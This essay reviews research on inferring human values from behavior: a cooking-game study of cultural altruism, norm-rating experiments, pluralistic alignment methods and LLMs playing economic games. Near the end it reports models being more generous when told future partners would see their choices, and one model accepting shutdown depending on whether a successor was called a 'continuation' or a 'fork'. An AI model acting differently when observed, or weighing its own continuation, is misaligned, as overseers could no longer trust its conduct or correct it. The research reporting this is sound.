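The learning system reduced each state to 18 numbers, which a small neural network turned into a reward. The numbers record the cook's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, which way the cook is facing, and how far the cook has carried an onion along the shortest path to the stove. They also record whether each cook has an onion and whether there are onions on the bridge or in the pot. They don't record whether the partner had called for help, what either player's score was, or whether the partner had helped before, so the learned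 reward can't depend on any of these, even if the participants' choices did.

The method also needs an assumption about how people choose. Here, the chance of a whole trip τ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_t r(s_t))

This applies Boltzmann rationality to whole routes. If one route's total reward is higher than another's by 1, participants should take it about 2.7 times as often. Rawat and Rust explain that economists interpret such formulas differently, supposing that people always choose the best option and that their choices look random because researchers cannot see everything those people see.

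The learning itself is a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. Train an agent by trial and error to earn as much of that reward as it can.
3. Compare how often the agent and the participants end up in each state.
4. Raise the reward for states that participants reached more often than the agent, lower it for states they reached less often, and go back to step 2.

For example, if participants ended 16 of 100 trips at the bridge and the agent ended only five there, the reward for an onion on the bridge would go up.

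The researchers trained agents on each group's trips and trained comparison agents on purely selfish and purely altruistic behavior. To compare the agents, they calculated a sharing ratio, the average reward per step on a trip to the bridge divided by the average reward per step on a trip to the pot. The table gives the ratios and the scaled rewards for three features.

| Training data | Onions in own pot | Onion on bridge | Other cook has onion | Sharing ratio |
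|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish behavior only | – | – | – | 0.43 |
| White participants | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Latino participants | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Altruistic behavior only | – | – | – | 0.78 |

The agents are in the right order, but the distances between them are hard to interpret. The white-trained agent is almost indistinguishable from the selfish one. The Latino-trained agent is nearly two-thirds of the way from the selfish agent to the altruistic one, although participants as a whole took only 16 percent of their onions to the bridge. Even the altruistic agent has a ratio below 1, so the ratio is not a rate of sharing. The rewards for helping differ by a factor of more than three, while the groups' giving differed by a factor of 1.7. Oliveira and colleagues report a single value for each reward, without a range, so we can't tell how much it would have changed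 with another sample of participants.

### New kitchens and a donation game

The researchers then tried the learned rewards in six rearranged kitchens. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six, from 0.53 to 0.81, compared with 0.32 to 0.50 for the white-trained agent. Oddly, the 0.81 came from a kitchen where helping took more steps than cooking. People would presumably help less when it takes more effort, but no participants played in these kitchens.

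In the donation game, one agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. Both pay expenses at each of 100 steps, usually 1 unit and sometimes 2. The first agent's income averages about 1.25 units a step, slightly more than its expenses. The second agent's income averages only 0.25, so it soon runs out of money. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate one unit.

The researchers transferred the rewards by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", worth 1 per step. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.08 for the white-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained one. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

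A donated unit keeps the other agent solvent for about one more step, which is worth 0.08 to the white-trained agent and 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent. If the donation later makes the donor run out one step sooner, the donor loses a reward of 1 and incurs the penalty of 1. By this rough calculation, the white-trained agent should donate when the chance of running out sooner is below about 4 percent, and the Latino-trained agent when it is below about 13 percent.

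The Latino-trained agent donated more often, and both agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other had run out. But this test could hardly have failed, because the researchers had treated an onion in the other cook's hands as equivalent to money in the other agent's account, which meant the agent with the larger weight would give at least as much. The result shows that the learned rewards can guide behavior in a new task, but not that the Latino participants would donate more than the white participants.

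Oliveira and colleagues recognize this. They suggest having both groups play the donation game, and write that a mismatch would mean the AI is "culturally misaligned". They cite the Maasai osotua experiment as a reason one narrow task may not capture a culture's values. They also list other limits, including the hand-picked features and the single altruistic behavior. Players weren't paid for points either, which may have exaggerated the group difference. They call the study a proof of concept. In a University of Washington announcement, the senior author, Rajesh Rao, goes further and suggests that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there.

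### The five checks

Participants' behavior changed even within the ten-minute study. Those who received onions in the second round gave about twice as many per soup in the third round as in the first, while those who received none hardly changed. The difference between Latino and white participants was statistically significant only in the first round, the one the agents learned from. One minute with a generous bot changed giving by about as much as the difference between the groups. Participants may have been following a stable rule of returning help, but the learned reward couldn't represent such a rule because it has no input for help received.

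Everyone was given the same description of the game. Presenting the two kitchens as one restaurant might have led players to share more, and perhaps changed the gap between the groups.

*Task.* Only the agents changed tasks. As a test of the participants' values, this check remains open.

The researchers did not compare how people played with how much they helped others outside the game. The University of Washington mentions earlier research in which 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children. That research makes a real group difference more plausible, but it involved different people and a different task.

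The researchers estimated the group effect from their first 100 participants and then set the sample size at 300. A new sample, balanced by gender, would be a much better test of that effect.

### Belief, skill and the purpose of the game

Oliveira and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was human. Participants who suspected that their partner was a bot had no reason to help it, however altruistic they were. People who regularly do paid online studies may well be suspicious. If white participants suspected a bot more often, they would have given less without caring less about other people.

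Skill also matters, because some participants were much faster than others, though all had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients and deliver a soup before they started. A fast player can more easily spare a few seconds for the bridge, but scores only 0.25 for giving one onion and delivering four soups, while a slow player who gives one onion and delivers one soup scores 1.0. Fast players also have more weight in the pooled training data because they made more trips.

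Participants may also have disagreed about the aim. The instructions told them to cook as many soups as possible, but their pay did not depend on it. Giving away onions would seem like a loss only to someone who took the score seriously. Another player might have cared about the two kitchens' total output and shared to raise it.

Any of these explanations could produce the same trips to the bridge, and the method would record a reward for helping in every case. The difference matters in the donation game, where a skilled cook has no advantage and nobody is competing for points.

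### An average of 110 people

Each agent learned from its group's pooled behavior. In both groups, the standard deviation of giving was larger than the mean. Since giving can't be negative, this implies that many people gave little or nothing and a few gave a lot.

Suppose an assistant knows only that its user is Latino. Using the group average would reduce its typical error in predicting the user's giving by about 2 percent. But if it adopted the learned rewards, it would treat the user as caring more than three times as much about a partner as a white user does. For a user who gave nothing in the game, this would be a stereotype and a bad prediction. Oliveira and colleagues warn that such a system could also pick up a community's prejudices, and they propose filtering what it learns and does. Designers would need another source of values to decide what to filter.

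### Changing the partner and testing skill

Every participant faced a bot in the same position, so the data can't separate concern for the partner from other reasons for going to the bridge. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a remedy. With two players, they write a player's reward as

R_1 = r_1 + λ_1 r_2

Here r_1 is what the player wants for itself, r_2 is what the partner wants, and λ_1 (lambda) is the player's altruism, which is negative for someone who likes harming others. Suppose one partner wants onions and another has no use for them. An altruist will stop bringing onions to the second partner, while someone who just likes carrying onions to the bridge will continue. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each player in two sufficiently different groups is enough to identify λ exactly, if the players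 behave as the model assumes.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks who worked two at a time. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.076 with data from one pair and 0.008 with data from all three pairs. An existing method that used data from only one pair did worse. When the researchers increased its agent's altruism, the partner was no better off and sometimes worse off, because the method had estimated the partner's goals incorrectly.

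The cooks were simulated, though, and the model assumes that players know what their partners want and are equally altruistic toward everyone. The Tsimane' who preferred to give to people in need don't fit the second assumption, and neither do Maasai men with their osotua partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis list altruism that depends on the situation as future work.

To measure skill, researchers could add a round in which participants cook alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a study that estimated how well people drove by assuming that they wanted to avoid obstacles. A solo round would likewise show how fast each participant can cook with nobody to help. It would also give people more practice, which matters because earlier methods that model human error usually treat a person's way of playing as fixed, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note.

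Beliefs about the partner are harder to recover from the trips. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses records that omit something the decision maker knew. Its method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. For a participant who ignored every call for help, the method might indicate that something is missing from the record, but it would be simpler to ask the participant whether the partner seemed real.

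### Groups found from choices

A system can group people by how they choose instead of starting from ethnic labels. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 Swiss train travelers, who each chose between two routes nine times. Their method learned what makes a route fast, cheap or comfortable, and sorted the travelers into groups that weigh these values differently.

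One set of weights for everyone matched 80.7 percent of the average traveler's choices, and three sets matched 84.5 percent. Some of that small gain is automatic, because the method assigns each traveler to the group that fits best. The three groups cared mostly about comfort (about 262 travelers), time (88) and cost (38). Business trips made up 23 percent of the time group but 9 percent of the whole sample, and shopping trips made up 16 percent of the cost group but 8 percent of the whole sample.

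The groups therefore partly reflect the purpose of the trip. The same woman might pay for speed on a Monday business trip and look for a cheap ticket on Saturday, so a system that had classified her as valuing time would mispredict her Saturday choice. This is again the problem of situational norms, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose adapting value systems to context as a next step. They also acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may disagree about what a value means. For example, an Au villager may see a large gift as a burden while a student sees it as generous, and reweighting a shared definition would not capture that difference.

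A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends the approach to sequences of actions and learns a way of acting for each group, so far in artificial problems. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids both clusters and demographic labels, on the grounds that group methods usually need stable, coherent groups. That seems sensible, given how much Tsimane' and Hadza players changed between visits.

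### Modeling individuals

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic information helps predict what a person will say. They trained language models to predict people's ratings of opinions, hate speech, toxic chats and moral questions. The models received either the person's demographics, some of the person's earlier ratings, or a short description of the person's values that another model wrote from those ratings.

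Earlier ratings helped most. The written descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the four large datasets. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was informative. Grouping people by their value descriptions also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Another advantage of written descriptions is that the people described can read them and object.

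This is good evidence against using ethnicity as a shortcut, but the raters gave up nothing by giving their ratings. Survey answers in Paraguay were more stable than choices in games, so the same method might do much worse at predicting who will give away onions.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared rewards. One person might put 70 percent of the weight on their own score and 30 percent on their partner's, while another does the reverse. Learning these weights takes less data than learning a separate reward for each person. But the method sets β to 1 for everyone, which assumes that all people choose equally reliably. It could therefore mistake a careless player for one with more evenly mixed values. The Zimbabwean games have the same ambiguity.

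Other methods try to infer the context behind a disagreement. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work that looks for hidden factors affecting people's preferences, though mainly to detect them. The paper itself aims to learn from anonymous feedback and then adapt an agent to individual users. This would protect the privacy of those who gave the feedback, but anonymous records can't show whether the same person would make the same choice a year later.

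A system can also learn about people's values by asking them questions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reviews methods that select informative comparisons for each person or build a reward from a conversation. In the cooking game, asking players a few questions about their partner and what the points were for would probably have distinguished the rival explanations better than observing thousands more trips.

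Learning what an individual prefers is still difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers, on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but not equally suited to a particular user. Leading reward models struggled with it. Sharing onions poses a similar problem, since giving two onions or none can be equally reasonable and the right choice depends only on the player's preferences.

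## What people expect of an AI that acts for them

The cooking agents learned from people who were playing for themselves, and nobody asked those people how a machine should play on their behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States a similar question. Participants rated how appropriate each possible choice would be in a dictator or ultimatum game, without playing it themselves. Some of them rated games in which one player had handed the decision to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

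### Paying people to agree

People who are asked what is right may give whatever answer makes them look good. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), got around this by paying people to guess what others would answer:

1. Raters read about a game in which one person has $10 and can give any whole number of dollars to another.
2. They rate each of the eleven possible gifts on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate".
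3. The experimenter picks one gift at random and pays a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it was the most common one.
4. The researchers score the ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them for each gift.
5. Other people, who know nothing about the ratings, play the game for real money.

A rater who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money still earns more by giving the answer he expects from everyone else. Raters can't talk to each other, so they have to rely on something they all know, most obviously a shared norm. The method therefore measures what people believe others approve of, and it would detect a norm that everyone privately rejected but thought the others held.

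Of the 107 people who rated this game, 83 percent called an even split very appropriate and 82 percent called giving nothing very inappropriate. Of the 52 students who then played it, 8 gave half and 16 gave nothing. The average gift was $2.46.

Krupka and Weber connect the ratings to the choices with a simple utility function:

u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the player keeps after action a, N(a) is the action's average appropriateness rating, and β and γ are their respective weights. With the fitted weights, one point of appropriateness is worth about $2.83 to the players. Keeping everything scored −0.80 and splitting evenly scored 0.87, a difference of 1.67 points, which is worth about $4.73. Splitting evenly costs the player $5, so the two options have nearly equal value to the player.

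In a second version, both players start with $5 and one of them may give or take. The possible final divisions are the same, but raters disapproved of taking, so the gap grew to 1.83 points, or $5.18. An even split was now worth slightly more than it cost, and 18 of 54 players chose it. This is good evidence that describing a choice differently can change which norm applies without changing how much people will pay to follow norms.

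People's willingness to give up money to act appropriately varied somewhat more across experiments than Krupka and Weber's description of it as "fairly constant" suggests. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one was worth $5.66 to players in their own data and $5.68 in one earlier experiment, but only $2.67 in another, which had 70 players.

The ratings don't seem to depend on the rater's role in the game. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found the same norms among dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties.

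### A language model as divider and responder

Niszczota and Antoniou's first experiment used a representative British sample of 1,153 adults and a £10 dictator game. About half rated a person's choices and the rest rated an LLM's. All participants earned £0.75, plus £0.50 for matching the most common answer. The table shows their average ratings, calculated from the published regression, next to what Krupka and Weber's students did.

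| Amount given, out of 10 | Students who gave it | Rating for a person | Rating for an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| 1 to 4 | 46% | −0.62 to 0.18 | −0.75 to −0.03 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 6 to 10 | 8% | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.40 |

The British ratings for a person are within 0.1 points of the American ones for all eleven gifts, although the two studies were more than ten years apart. Few results from the games have replicated this closely. But both samples come from rich English-speaking countries, so the match is no evidence of how the Hadza or the Au would rate the gifts.

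Raters considered an even split the most appropriate choice for both a person and an LLM. They judged every gift from £0 to £7 less appropriate when it came from an LLM. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly disapprove of low offers from machines, and that this shifts expectations toward more equal offers.

The figures only partly support this, because the even split lost about as much approval as the stingy gifts did. In Krupka and Weber's formula, only the differences between options affect a choice. An even split scores higher than keeping everything by 1.53 points for a person and 1.43 for an LLM, so the norm gives an LLM no extra reason to share. Perhaps raters disliked the delegation, whatever the split. The shift toward generosity appears among very generous gifts, where giving away all £10 scores 0.65 points below an even split for a person but only 0.38 below it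 for an LLM.

The wording of the instructions may explain that tilt, since they stated that the LLM would receive the £10 and could keep it. A machine has no obvious use for £10, so raters may have seen little harm in it giving the money away. If so, they were judging a machine that plays for itself more than one that acts for a user.

In the second experiment, the instructions made it clear that the money would go to the person. A representative sample of 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. Some read about two people, some about an LLM that made the offer, and some about an LLM that responded to it.

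Raters considered it about as appropriate for an LLM to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. They judged rejections of low offers no differently when an LLM rather than a person made the offer, but they found rejecting offers above half 0.12 to 0.17 points more acceptable when the offer came from an LLM. Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that a machine should not be too generous with its user's money. That is plausible, but the effect is modest. Raters still thought the responder should accept $8 from either one, scoring rejection at about −0.41 when an LLM made the offer and −0.56 when a person did.

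### Conduct, approval and instructions

A system that learned from the students would give away about a quarter of the money, while one that learned from the raters would give half. The raters' standards for people and for LLMs agree on the best choice and differ mainly on the other choices.

These results don't show what people would want from their own assistant, because the raters were predicting each other's opinions of somebody else's machine. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a well-known case in which what people approve of differs from what they want for themselves. People agree that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if that saves more lives, but they would not want to own such a car.

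Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis have studied instructions more directly, in a program planned for 3,200 participants. Participants decide how an AI agent will play for them by setting its rules or goals, choosing its training data or writing its prompt. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports that, in the first results, people made more prosocial choices through an AI than in person in the dictator game. But they cooperated less through an AI in three games where both players choose whether to cooperate. They were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money.

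If these results hold up, no simple correction to data on how people play will show how they want an AI assistant to play for them. Making the assistant more generous than the players would move it toward what people want in the dictator game, but away from what they want in the other three games.

### Choosing what to learn

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from human behavior. The best argument for learning from behavior is that people have to give something up when they choose. A player in the dictator game who gives away $3 shows what sharing is worth to her more convincingly than a survey answer could. The approach also lets people decide what matters to them, and a machine that is unsure of their wishes has a reason to check before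 doing anything drastic.

The games show that people often do things they might not defend. Nearly a third of the students made the choice that most raters called very inappropriate. In an experiment by Edward Lazear and colleagues, which Krupka and Weber reanalyze, dictators could leave with $10 without the recipient ever learning that there had been a game. Most of them left, and average giving fell by about half.

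Many people who share when they have to choose would evidently rather avoid the choice. Raters were far more forgiving of leaving (−0.07) than of staying and keeping everything (−0.80). An assistant that quietly kept the money for its user would let the user avoid the choice in the same way. As with the woman who lends money to her cousins when they ask, the assistant would have to ask whether its user wanted that.

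Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should be aligned with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context, so there may be no fixed set for an AI system to match. People who disagree about what is good may still agree on how an assistant should behave. We already expect different conduct from a broker and a referee, whatever we think about fairness in general.

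The rating studies partly support this view, since raters treated dividing money and refusing it as different jobs for an LLM. But an assistant may need a norm where none exists. When both players were people, rejecting $4 out of $10 scored −0.02, which is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. People can also agree within a community but not across communities, as in the Tsimane' villages, which held very different views of the right gift.

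Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let different systems follow different standards. This works within one village but doesn't settle how an assistant should divide money between people from two villages. The rating method also finds the existing convention in whatever group the raters are trying to match, not the negotiated agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the choice of group explicit by having participants born inside and outside the United States rate tipping and lateness while matching different reference groups. A designer using this method would also have to choose a reference group.

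A third approach is to ask people for their considered judgments, preferably after explaining the game and showing them how others play it. Hardly anyone has had an AI divide money for them, so there is little behavior to learn from. Reflection also lets people correct the confusion of first-time players, such as those who gave money to computers in the public goods game.

The usual objection to stated judgments is that people risk nothing by making them and may not act on them. Eighty-three percent of the raters gave an even split the highest rating, but only 15 percent of the players split their money evenly. The raters and players were different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was a hypocrite. The bonus doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards raters for predicting what others will say, not for acting on their own judgments.

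The ratings did, however, correctly predict that more players would split evenly when they had to take money to get more than half. Stated norms seem to be a better guide to how behavior will change than to how much people will give.

Researchers could give stated judgments real consequences by asking people to write instructions for an assistant that will divide real money, before they know whether they will be the giver or the recipient. The same people could also play for themselves, and instruct an assistant that works only for their side. Comparing the three would show how much one person's conduct, considered judgment and wishes differ, which none of these studies shows.

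Until someone does this, the most sensible default seems to be for an assistant to follow norms in how it treats other people, and to follow the user's instructions within those limits. Records of behavior are most useful for predicting what the other side will accept.

### Language models as players

An assistant built on a language model also has its own tendencies. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six mostly small models play the ultimatum game for stakes of $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent of the stake for GPT-5 mini to 68 percent for the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model offered another AI about 92 percent when playing for itself but about 20 percent when advising a person.

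The size of the stake also mattered for most of the models. When playing for itself, a DeepSeek model offered a person half of any stake. According to the fitted regression, it offered another AI 54 percent of $10 but only 6 percent of $10,000.

The largest offers may not reflect kindness, because the models often explained them as the safest way to avoid a rejection. One model gave this reason for suggesting that a person keep $1 and offer $9. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations may not show how a model arrived at its offer. Running the same prompts as a dictator game would be a better test of kindness, as it is with people.

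Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with five commercial models. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better, and the researchers multiplied them all by a common factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling doesn't change the strategic problem, but it changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative.

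The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. Some of this difference may come from the wording, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but told the models to maximize a reward. The English prompts don't have this problem, and their results are enough to show that a cooperation rate measured at one scale may not hold at another.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) investigates why more capable models cooperate. Each model chose between packages of tasks that earned credits for itself and for another model. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 were more generous to some of the other models when the prompt stated that future partners would see their choices, which suggests a concern for reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous either way, so reputation is a poor explanation for its generosity.

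Even so, changing one word could greatly change a model's choices. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown so that a model described as its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits, but it almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompt described both as copies with the same context. Perrault and Wilder do not expect results from one setting to predict behavior in others very well.

Researchers have an advantage in studying models because they can look inside them and intervene. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small Llama model that gave 46 percent in the dictator game. People give about 28 percent on average, so the model's default was closer to what people approve of than to what they do. The model gave 22 percent when prompted to be selfish.

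The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under generous and selfish prompts and used the difference to steer it. Steering toward generosity raised dictator game giving, ultimatum offers and public goods contributions. In a trust game, the share of its money that the model sent rose from 16 to 43 percent. The same steering hardly changed its answers to three reasoning puzzles. Sharing in these games therefore seems to have a common internal cause in this model, which no one has shown for human players. But a single word in the prompt can strengthen or weaken that cause, so it is not yet a stable value.
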